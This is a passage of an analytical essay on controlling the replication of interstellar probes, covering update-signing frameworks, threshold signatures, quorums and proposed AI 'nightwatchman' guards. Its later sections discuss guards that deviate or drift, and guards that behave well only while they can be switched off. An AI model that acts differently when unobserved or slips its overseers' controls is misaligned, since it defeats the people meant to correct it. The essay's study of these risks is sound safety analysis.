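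A wrongful approval is much harder to undo if the offspring inherit the fault. If a faulty module approves every request and each descendant builds ten copies, the sixth generation contains a million machines. A 20-hop expansion has about a million probes, so to keep the chance of even one such fault below 1 per cent, each probe's chance would have to be below about one in 100 million. The mission could survive wrongful refusals by about one probe in ten.

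Copying also spreads the more dangerous error, a verifier that has become too lax, because a probe with this fault leaves more than its share of descendants. A probe whose verifier has become too strict leaves few or none to inherit the fault. The officers who allegedly set their codes to zeros needed a reason to do so, but a lax verifier can spread among replicating probes without anyone intending it.

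A wrongful refusal is recoverable as long as the stranded probe keeps its copy switched off and requests a licence from home. At hop 10 the answer takes 200 years, but the probe loses only time. By contrast, an order to stop an unlicensed line arrives just as late, and the line's machines can ignore it. An origin should therefore set its delegated keys to refuse in doubtful cases and leave appeals to the root key.

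This advice works only if the origin still exists when the appeal arrives and the probe's verifier still accepts the root key. A shared flaw, such as certificates that expire too early, could also cause refusals that strand every probe in the same generation. An origin that was spreading to escape its own destruction might reasonably accept more risk of wrongful approval. Britain is in a similar position with its submarines, because a wrongful refusal after a nuclear attack could not be corrected.

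### Where the comparison fails

No American commander ever used the predelegated authority, but this is weak evidence that delegation is safe, because the conditions for using it never arose and the holders were unusually easy to supervise. Eisenhower had a senior defence official meet the commanders to make sure they understood the instructions the same way. The Department of Defense investigates and medically screens people who work with nuclear weapons, re-examines them periodically, and requires at least two qualified people present whenever anyone has access to a weapon. By hop 10 of the reference mission, 1,023 probes would hold delegated keys, and people at home would have seen only the first in person.

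Even close supervision can fail. In 2007, the US Air Force mistakenly flew six live nuclear warheads from North Dakota to Louisiana. Anderson describes how checks by storage handlers, ground crews, a control centre and the plane's navigator should have caught the error. All of them failed, partly because people relied on one another and skipped steps. If each check failed independently one time in ten, five failures in a row would happen once in 100,000 loadings. Machines don't skip steps out of boredom, but copies of a machine can share a design flaw, which makes their failures just as dependent.

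Warheads, unlike probes, don't multiply by themselves. American designers must keep the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation in normal conditions below one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime. For the 7,000 weapons covered by Kennedy's order, that standard would keep the total risk below seven in a million. If Wiley's 100 billion probes each had a one in a billion chance of starting an unlicensed line, about a hundred would do so.

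The lock's design is the part of the nuclear precedent that applies least well to probes. A permissive action link can defeat a thief by ruining the weapon, because very few thieves can build another. Ruining a probe's verifier does little to stop a captor whose factory can build a probe without one. A tamper mechanism would have to destroy the factory, its control system and every copy of the building instructions, including the three that Freitas's design buries on a moon, before the captor could build a second factory elsewhere.

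However, the captor cannot rebuild the delegated key, because the building instructions do not contain it. Destroying the key would at least stop the captor from issuing licences that honest probes accept.

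## Requiring several signers: software repositories and groups of probes

If each licence needed signatures from several probes, a captor who extracted one delegated key couldn't issue licences with it alone. Nuclear forces have a similar two-person rule, but software repositories (the servers from which computers download programs and updates) are a closer model, because their designers have had to plan for thieves who steal some of the signing keys and go unnoticed for a while.

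### Dividing authority among keys

In August 2008 an intruder broke into a Red Hat system and used the company's key to sign malicious versions of OpenSSH, a program for remote logins. Around the same time, someone broke into the server that signed software for Fedora, a related version of Linux. Fedora switched to a new key, but it signed the package that delivered the new key with the old one, which the intruder might have had. Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues (2010), in *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems*, describe both break-ins and propose The Update Framework (TUF), which divides authority among four roles with separate keys:

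- The root role lists the public keys for every role and how many of them must sign.
- The targets role lists the files that users may install, with a digest of each.
- The snapshot role lists the current version of every other list except the timestamp, so that an attacker can't mix old lists with new ones.
- The timestamp role signs a short-lived statement naming the latest snapshot, so that a user's computer can tell when its information is out of date.

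The targets role can delegate part of its authority. In a trial version for the Python Package Index (PyPI), where programmers publish code, Samuel and colleagues gave each of more than 8,000 libraries its own delegated role. A developer could sign any version of one library and nothing else.

Suppose a developer releases a new version of a library called starmap. The developer signs a list containing the new file's digest, and the repository signs a new snapshot and timestamp. Under the specification of The Update Framework, a user's computer then does the following:

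1. Fetch any newer root lists in order, accepting each only if enough holders of the previous root keys and enough holders of the new ones signed it.
2. Check the timestamp's signature and expiry date, and reject it if it is older than the last one seen.
3. Check that the snapshot matches the timestamp and has a valid signature.
4. Follow the delegations from the targets list to the developer's list, checking that every delegation on the way covers starmap.
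5. Download the file and compare its digest with the one on the developer's list.

If each role needs only one signature, a thief who can also intercept the user's downloads gains the following powers.

| Keys stolen | What the thief can do |
|---|---|
| Snapshot, targets, or both | Nothing yet |
| Timestamp, alone or with targets | Hide new updates until other lists expire |
| Timestamp and snapshot | Hide updates and mix old files with new ones |
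| Timestamp, snapshot and targets | Install malicious software |
| Root | Install malicious software and replace every other key |

Samuel and colleagues recommend requiring at least two signatures for the root and targets roles. They warn that keys stored together are no safer than a single key. Many repositories sign timestamps and snapshots automatically, so an intruder on the server may get both keys at once.

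Delegation doesn't add this protection by itself, because the delegated role can sign without the role that appointed it. A long chain of probe certificates creates more keys to steal, whereas a quorum increases the number a thief needs.

### Where repositories use it

Google's Fuchsia operating system uses TUF for updates, according to Fuchsia's *Software Update System*, and Docker adopted it in 2015 for signing packaged software. PyPI has taken much longer. *PEP 458* (Kuppusamy, Diaz and colleagues, 2013) set out a plan, and the Python Software Foundation generated keys at a public ceremony in October 2020, but EuroPython's *It's happening* (2024) reported that the plan was still not in production. *RSTUF v1.0.0 Release* (de Araujo, 2025) announced the first stable version of a tool meant to make the work easier. The plan's status is still "Accepted" rather than "Final".

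Under this plan, PyPI would sign the packages with its own online keys, so the plan mainly guards against tampering between PyPI and its users. A follow-up proposal would let developers sign too. *Diplomat* (2016) estimated that careful delegation could protect over 99 per cent of PyPI's users even if an attacker controlled the repository unnoticed for a month.

None of this stops an authorised publisher from signing something harmful, as one participant objected in a forum discussion of *PEP 458*. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) reports that in March 2026 attackers compromised two popular packages, LiteLLM and Telnyx, through an outside tool that both projects used. A captured probe resembles such a publisher, because its key is genuine and its requests look normal.

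Uptane adapts TUF for vehicles and uses two repositories. One holds all the approved software, and the other, the director, specifies what each vehicle should install. A vehicle that runs all the checks installs software only if the two repositories agree on it, so an attacker who controls only the director can't introduce new software. The project's list of adopters includes HERE, Airbiquity and Torizon. According to the list, one version of the vehicle software leaves out Uptane's checks, for users who want TUF without the added complexity.

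An origin could divide licensing in the same way. It would approve the building instructions with the root key, and a group of probes would decide who may build from them.

### One signature from several holders

TUF collects a separate signature from each signer. In a threshold signature scheme, signers each hold a share of the private key and jointly make a single signature, and none of them ever has the whole key. These schemes depend on secret sharing, which Adi Shamir published in 1979.

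Suppose five probes are to share the key 5 so that any three can use it. Whoever sets up the scheme chooses a curve that has the value 5 at x = 0, such as

y = 5 + 3x + x²,

and gives each probe one point on it, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17. Probes 1 to 5 receive 9, 15, 6, 16 and 11. Three points determine a curve of this kind, so any three probes can find its value at zero. For probes 1, 2 and 3, the calculation is

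3 × 9 − 3 × 15 + 1 × 6 = −12,

which is the same as 5 when only remainders count, because −12 + 17 = 5. The multipliers 3, −3 and 1 depend only on which probes take part. Without probe 3's share, the other two can't narrow down the key at all, because each possible share from 0 to 16 would give a different key.

Reassembling the key to sign with it would expose it to the machine that did the sum. FROST, which Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024), in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, specify, avoids this. In a Schnorr signature, the signer picks a random number k and publishes a value calculated from it. Hashing that value with the public key and the message gives a number c, and the signer then calculates

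z = k + c × key.

Each probe can calculate its own part of z. If the three probes choose the random numbers 4, 2 and 8, and c is 2, then

- probe 1 sends 4 + 2 × 3 × 9 = 58, which leaves 7
- probe 2 sends 2 − 2 × 3 × 15 = −88, which leaves 14
- probe 3 sends 8 + 2 × 1 × 6 = 20, which leaves 3.

The parts add up to 24, which leaves 7. A single signer with the key 5 and the random number 14 would get the same result, since 14 + 2 × 5 = 24. (The real protocol gives each signer two random numbers and ties them to the message and the list of signers, to prevent a known type of forgery.)

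FROST needs two rounds of messages. In the first, the signers send values calculated from random numbers, and in the second, they send their parts of the signature. Between stars 10 light-years apart, the two rounds take 40 years, or 20 if the signers send the first set of values in advance. If a signer doesn't reply, the attempt fails and the others must start again without it. Connolly and colleagues note that FROST would not resist a quantum computer.

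Researchers are developing quantum-resistant threshold schemes. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) invited submissions in January 2026, after a second public draft in March 2025. By October 2026, NIST had listed 60 entries from three rounds of previews, which precede the full submissions. The entries include FROST, three threshold versions of ML-DSA and some hash-based schemes.

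A plain list of signatures would probably suit probes better than a threshold signature. Three of the smallest ML-DSA signatures take up about 7 kilobytes, and collecting them takes one exchange of messages. The signers can use different schemes, so a break in one doesn't expose them all. The origin can also see who signed, which a threshold signature hides because it looks like a single signer's signature.

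### A three-of-five quorum

Suppose a probe needs signatures from three of five designated signers before it can activate a copy. The next table assumes that each signer has a 1 per cent chance of capture and a 10 per cent chance of having failed, independently of the others, and that all the captors cooperate.

| Signatures required | Chance that captors hold enough keys | Chance that too few signers still work | Captured signers needed to license two machines under one name |
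|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1% | 10% | 1 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.1% | 0.05% | None |
| 3 of 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.9% | 1 |
| 4 of 5 | 1 in 20 million | 8% | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 41% | 5 |

The last column matters because it is impossible to tell from a licence whether duplicates exist. Any two groups of three drawn from five signers share at least one member. If that member is honest, it can remember signing the first licence and will refuse to license a second machine as 12-A. A captured member can instead join two honest signers to license one machine and the other two to license another. Requiring four signatures prevents this unless captors hold three keys, but the group then stops working if it loses more than one member.

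A quorum also protects well against mutation. If one signing module in a thousand develops a fault that makes it approve everything, about one group of five in 100 million will have three faulty modules, roughly the rate a 20-hop expansion needs. The calculation does not hold if the signers inherit the same fault from a common parent.

If all five signers are in the same star system as the requesting probe, approval takes hours at most. But the reference mission sends only one probe to each star, so that probe would have to build the other signers, and whoever captured its factory would control all five. Even if the signers were built separately, a captor who reached one could probably travel to the rest. If the chance of a single event taking all five were one in a thousand, that would be a hundred times the chance of three independent captures.

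Signers at stars 10 light-years away are harder to capture together, but each request takes at least 20 years. If the probe requests signatures on landing, any signer within 25 light-years can reply before the copy is finished. If the signers require an inspection report on the finished copy, the mission is delayed by 20 years per hop, or 400 years over 20 hops, compared with 4,200 years if it waits for the origin at each hop.

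However, a distant signer has only the information that the requesting probe transmits. The signer can check the probe's identity and count its licences, but someone who has captured the probe can send a false inspection report.

### A captor's own quorum

A quorum is weakest when every licensed probe can become a signer. Suppose the rule accepts signatures from any three licensed probes, and a captured probe has a quota of three copies. It obtains three genuine licences and builds the copies. Because its factory made their signing modules, the captor knows all three private keys and can approve any number of further copies alone. In the reference mission, a quota of two is enough for this attack, because the captured probe's own key provides the third signature.

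TUF's rule that each key counts only once doesn't help, because the three keys are different. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack, in which one party pretends to be many.

Raising the threshold only delays the captor. If a licence needed 100 signatures and each probe made two copies, the captor would hold 127 keys after six generations. The copies could reach that number in 300 years if they stayed in the same star system and honest signers kept approving what looked like ordinary requests.

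### Signers from separate lineages

The origin could launch five probes and require signatures from three of their five lineages. A captured probe could then supply only one of the three required signatures, however many descendants it built. The names in the certificates show which launched probe each signer descends from, so a verifier can check that the signatures come from three different lineages.

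This works only if the lineages travel close together. Two probes each 100 light-years from home, on routes 60 degrees apart, are also 100 light-years from each other, so asking the origin would be as quick as asking the other probe. The origin would therefore have to send all five lineages into each region, where the same captor might find several of them.

Security also depends on which members may vote. If one probe in a thousand is captured, a lineage at hop 10 has, as before, about a 64 per cent chance of containing a captured member. If any member could cast its lineage's vote by radio, captors would have about a 75 per cent chance of controlling at least three of the five votes.

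TUF restricts developers to named files, and signers could be restricted in a similar way. Each signer's certificate could list the few nearby probes whose requests it may approve, so that a captor would need to control three of five particular signers. A signer at hop 10 is compromised if a captor has taken it or any of its nine ancestors, which has about a 1 per cent chance of happening. The chance of losing a given quorum then falls to about one in 100,000, as in the table. However, distant members of a lineage couldn't replace a failed signer, so three failures among the five would stop copying in that neighbourhood until the origin intervened.

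### Members chosen by the origin

Changing the membership of TUF's main roles requires the root key. An origin could likewise publish a signed list of five signers, and probes could not add to it by creating child probes.

A permanent group would not last. Suppose each signer works for 1,000 years on average and is equally likely to fail in any year. The third failure, which leaves too few signers, comes after an average of

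1,000 × (1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3) = 783 years.

This is sooner than a single signer would fail, and in the reference mission it falls between hops 5 and 6. The frontier would also move steadily away from the group.

The origin could instead appoint new groups as the probes advance. Each probe would send its public key home when it landed, and the origin would choose signers from different branches. An appointment would reach a probe at hop n 20n years after it landed, but the frontier advances only one hop in 150 years. On a straight route, a probe landing at any hop up to 18 would have an appointed signer within 20 light-years, so it could get an answer before it finished building. At hop 20, the nearest appointed signer would be at hop 17, and the answer would arrive 10 years late. The other members of the group would be on neighbouring branches, perhaps further away.

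This works much better than asking the origin for every licence, because the origin approves each signer once and its distance then matters less. The origin still can't tell whether a captor made the signer's key, but it can limit each branch to one seat. It should also appoint spare signers, because an appointment takes 340 years to reach hop 17. With the same average lifetime, there is a 15 per cent chance that at least three of five signers will have failed by the time it arrives.

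Letting the surviving probes elect replacements for dead signers would be quicker, but a captor could offer a probe whose key it knew each time a seat became vacant. Lowering the threshold after a signer dies is also dangerous, since a captor can make a signer appear dead by jamming its radio. TUF has no safe automatic repair for a root role that has lost too many keys. Its operators must deliver new keys by some other route, which a distant probe may not have.

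### Waiting for objections

Signers could also announce each request to one another and wait before approving it. They have to enforce the wait themselves, because a captured probe could ignore any objections.

Suppose the signers are 10 light-years from the requesting probe and up to 20 light-years apart. They receive the request in year 10, announce it to each other, and wait 20 years before signing. If a captor has asked different signers to license two machines under the same name, those who received the later request will hear about the earlier one before they sign. The licence reaches the probe in year 40, before the 50 years of building are over. Giving every signer time to reply to an announcement would take another 20 years. The licence would then arrive in year 60, adding 10 years to each hop and 200 years to a 20-hop mission.

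The signers also need a rule for how to treat silence. If they treat it as consent, a captor who can jam their announcements can still get duplicate licences. If they treat it as an objection, one failed signer can block every request. They could instead wait to hear from three of the other four, but the group would then stop working after two signers failed, just as it would if every licence needed four signatures.

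## A trusted guard on every probe

Signers at other stars have to rely on whatever report the requesting probe sends them. A supervising system aboard the probe could inspect the finished copy directly and apply the origin's rules on the spot. *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), an article from the research nonprofit Forethought, proposes such a guard for every star that people settle. It develops a remark in a supplement to AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which recommends delaying superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", a government that only enforces contracts, protects property and defends its citizens.

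### The nightwatchman's powers

Forethought is mainly concerned with inhabited colonies. If settlers from one galaxy conquer another, the neighbours may need millions of years to learn of it and respond, so rules need local enforcement that prevents violations instead of punishing them. The guard would prevent a wasteful race to claim new stars, suffering on an astronomical scale, and acts that could destroy other civilizations. One such act is triggering vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy all matter in its path. JordanStone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, counts self-replicating machines among such dangers.

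The guard would keep a "decisive strategic advantage", or enough power to defeat anyone else in the colony. It would watch for attempts to build superweapons, launch spacecraft, create rival superintelligences or interfere with its monitoring, which might mean watching every large factory. It would stop any probe from leaving without a copy of itself aboard. It could also enforce contracts between star systems and perhaps collect taxes. Forethought accepts that very slow probes and probes that cannot replicate would not need a guard. But the first dangerous probe must carry one, because a rogue colony might outrun or overpower a guard sent later.

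No arrangement of keys can stop copies built without a working verifier, but the rule about departing probes would stop them too if a guard controlled the factory and the launch site.

Forethought acknowledges serious drawbacks. Rules that were too broad and too hard to change could permanently block moral and social progress, while offenders would get around or rewrite rules that were too narrow or too easy to change. Identical guards might all share one bug, and the surveillance would make the future worse for people who value freedom or privacy. The guards could switch themselves off once people had settled every reachable star, ideally after the expansion of the universe had cut the galaxies off from one another. Forethought would still probably oppose the idea if nobody could guarantee that a guard would enforce only its narrow rules.

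The article suggests keeping guards faithful with backups, error correction and formally verified software, meaning software mathematically proven to meet its specification. Guards would accept new rules from "legitimate authorities", but the article doesn't explain how a guard would recognise one, and it never mentions keys or signatures. Signed updates are the obvious answer, but anyone who stole the signing key could then rewrite the rules of every guard within range.

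### Copying the guard faithfully

In *AGI and lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that artificial general intelligence would make it possible to preserve a detailed set of values perfectly, and to build institutions that pursue those values for millions or even trillions of years. Much of this depends on digital error correction, which could also be applied to a guard.

Suppose the guard's program fills one petabyte, and each stored bit has about 1.5 chances in 100 billion of flipping on any given day, a rough figure for ordinary computer memory. The probe stores several copies of every bit and resets them each day to the majority value. An error survives only if most copies of a bit flip on the same day. With three copies, about 300,000 errors would survive over a 20-hop expansion in which about a million probes each run for 150 years. With five copies, the chance of even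 one would be about 1 in 65,000. If radiation made flips a hundred times as common, about 15 errors would survive with five copies, but seven copies would be enough.

This protects the stored program, but a guard that learns from 150 years of experience may come to act differently even if its original program is intact. The probe could keep a sealed copy of the guard as it was at launch. Before each licence, the probe would start that copy afresh, give it the same evidence as the current guard, and compare their decisions. The check works only if the evidence is complete and the current guard doesn't control the comparison.

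In the discussion of *The control problem*, one participant objected to a similar claim that error-correcting codes could keep an AI's copies uncorrupted almost indefinitely, saying that such claims attribute a "magical quality" to the codes. A code can restore a flipped bit because the correct value is on record. No record contains the correct decision for a situation that nobody foresaw, so comparing the successor with the stored guard can show that the successor has changed, but not which of them is right.

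Freezing the guards also has a drawback, because frozen guards cannot correct a mistake in their original rules. But if two branches of a civilization never change their guards, each branch can expect the other's guard to make the same decisions as its own, without exchanging messages. The branches could even make commitments on each other's behalf, with signatures to prove them genuine. If the guards may change, a signature still proves which key signed a promise, but not that the present guard will keep it. The branches would then have to compare their guards from time to time, and each comparison between the origin and hop 20 takes 400 years.

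### Inspecting a copy before signing

In a licence scheme, the guard could hold the delegated key and sign only after an inspection:

1. It compares the building instructions with the digest that the origin approved.
2. It watches the factory build the copy's signing hardware and tests samples from the same batch.
3. It installs its own program in the copy and checks the program's digest.
4. It gives the new verifier deliberately bad licences and the new guard a set of difficult cases, and compares the results with its own.
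5. The new guard generates a key pair. If everything is in order, the old guard signs one statement that licenses the copy and certifies its key.

A trusted guard can use judgement, which a fixed quota cannot. If one copy in a thousand had a dangerous defect, a million copies would include about 1,000 defective ones, and modules that only counted signatures would license them all. Guards that caught 99 per cent would license about ten. A 20-hop expansion needs a rate of no more than one licensed defective copy per 100 million made, so its guards could miss only one defective copy in 100,000. These figures apply only to random defects, not to those chosen by a captor, who would look for defects that the guards miss.

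The guard would also have information that the origin lacks. It could use this information to license a replacement for a copy that broke down before departure, or to refuse a copy meant for a star that another branch had already reached. It would make these decisions alone, like a commander with predelegated nuclear authority.

A guard's approval is only as trustworthy as the guard itself. The guard runs on hardware that an earlier probe built and its current probe repairs, so a licence at hop 20 depends on every guard in the line being sound. If each guard had a one in a thousand chance of being unsound, about 2 per cent of the lines reaching hop 20 would contain at least one unsound guard.

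An origin could reduce this dependence by dividing the authority. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes a guard to keep the peace on Earth, and suggests that one system might decide what to do, another check that the action is within the guard's remit, and another carry it out. On a probe, a licence could require signatures from both the guard and a sealed module with a quota of two.

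| Event | Module with a quota of two | Guard with the only key | Both must sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| A finished copy is defective | The module licenses it | The guard refuses if it finds the defect | The guard refuses if it finds the defect |
| A licensed copy breaks down before departure | No replacement | The guard can license a replacement | No replacement, unless the module has a spare signature |
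| A thief extracts the module's key | Unlimited licences | No such key exists | No licences without the guard |
| The guard deviates | No guard exists | Unlimited licences | Two licences, until the guard extracts the module's key |

With patience and a factory, a deviant guard could eventually extract the key from the module. If the module erased its key after the second signature, a guard that deviated later could not extract it.

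### How a guard could protect the key

A self-erasing module reacts only when an attack reaches its sensors, but a guard could react to the preparations. A captor would probably build practice modules first, and a guard watching the factory would see signing hardware being made that no copy needed. The guard could then erase the delegated key before anyone touched the real module. It could also refuse the kind of fraudulent request that DigiNotar's modules signed, because it can check whether the machine named in a licence exists.

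The guard also has the advantage of being in control from the start. An uncrewed probe has nobody aboard to plot against the guard, so the main threats are the probe's own control system and visitors from elsewhere. Visitors with better weapons might defeat the guard, but it needs only a moment to erase the key.

Guards could also send one another regular signed messages, so that an unexpected silence would raise the alarm. If a probe left at a tenth of light speed when the messages stopped, a guard ten light-years away would notice the silence 90 years before the probe arrived. A captor who had the key could keep sending the messages, so this works best if the guard erases the key before a captor can get it.

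### How a guard could make matters worse

A module that only signs two licences accepts very few kinds of input, but the guard has to interpret images, measurements and messages. An attacker can try to deceive it through any of these. If the parent was captured, its factory may also have built the guard's processor and instruments to mislead the guard.

The guard's power makes its failure more dangerous. An outsider has to get past the probe's defences, extract a key and take over the factory, while a deviant guard would already control all three. Under Forethought's proposal, nothing else at that star would be strong enough to stop it.

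Exact copying also spreads any flaw in the original design. Forethought considers using several very different designs, but notes that each extra design raises the chance that at least one is flawed. Suppose each of two designs has an independent 10 per cent chance of a flaw that leads to runaway copying. Using one design on every probe gives a 10 per cent chance of disaster, while giving each design to half the probes raises it to 19 per cent, because one flawed design is enough to cause disaster.

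If every probe instead carries both guards and a licence needs both signatures, a bad licence can be issued only if both designs are flawed, which lowers the chance to 1 per cent. Wrongful refusals become more common because either guard can block a sound copy, but an expansion can tolerate many of them. A flawed guard could still attack the other or build copies without verifiers, so neither guard should control the factory alone.

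Risk also grows with the number of guards. *What to do in a vulnerable universe* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's point that 100 billion settled systems would face 100 billion centuries of risk every century. A guard that only issued licences could limit its share of that risk by shutting down permanently once its copies had left, but anyone who later captured the factory it left behind could use it unopposed.

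### What evidence would decide between them

The strongest evidence that a guard can be trusted would be the proof Forethought asks for, that the guard can enforce only its narrow rules. For a probe, the proof would have to cover the hardware as well as the program, because a proof about the program alone would assume that the processor runs it correctly. Each parent would also need a reliable way to show that its factory had built the hardware as designed.

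Experiments could test whether a guard protects a key better than a simple module does. Researchers could build two replicas of a probe, one with a guard and one with a simple module, and give skilled attackers the full design and several years with each replica. The main measure would be how often the attackers obtained a valid licence for an unapproved machine. If they succeeded less often against the guard, its ability to notice an attack would outweigh the risk from its extra inputs.

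Researchers could test for drift by copying a guard through thousands of simulated generations, each with its own experiences, and then giving the original and the last guard the same cases. Different decisions would reveal drift. To find a flaw that both shared, researchers would need cases whose right answers they had settled independently.

Passing such tests would show much less than failing them. If n independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate is probably below about 3/n. Showing that it is below one in 100 million would take about 300 million flawless trials. A 20-hop expansion makes only about a million copies, so even a perfect record would rule out only rates above roughly one in 350,000. Forethought wants the expected number of failures, across all civilizations and the whole future, to be far below one. For 100 billion guards to have an expected 0.01 failures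 in total, each guard's chance of failing must be one in 10 trillion, which only a proof could establish.

In a reply to *A nightwatchman on every probe* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader suggested increasing people's resources tenfold at a time within the solar system, and checking for problems after each step, before anyone leaves for other stars. Guarded replicators could go through similar stages on nearby moons, where people could inspect and stop them. A guard that failed even with help close by would be a poor choice for a probe. But a guard might behave well only because people could still switch it off, so some tests would have to convince it that it was already light-years from home.
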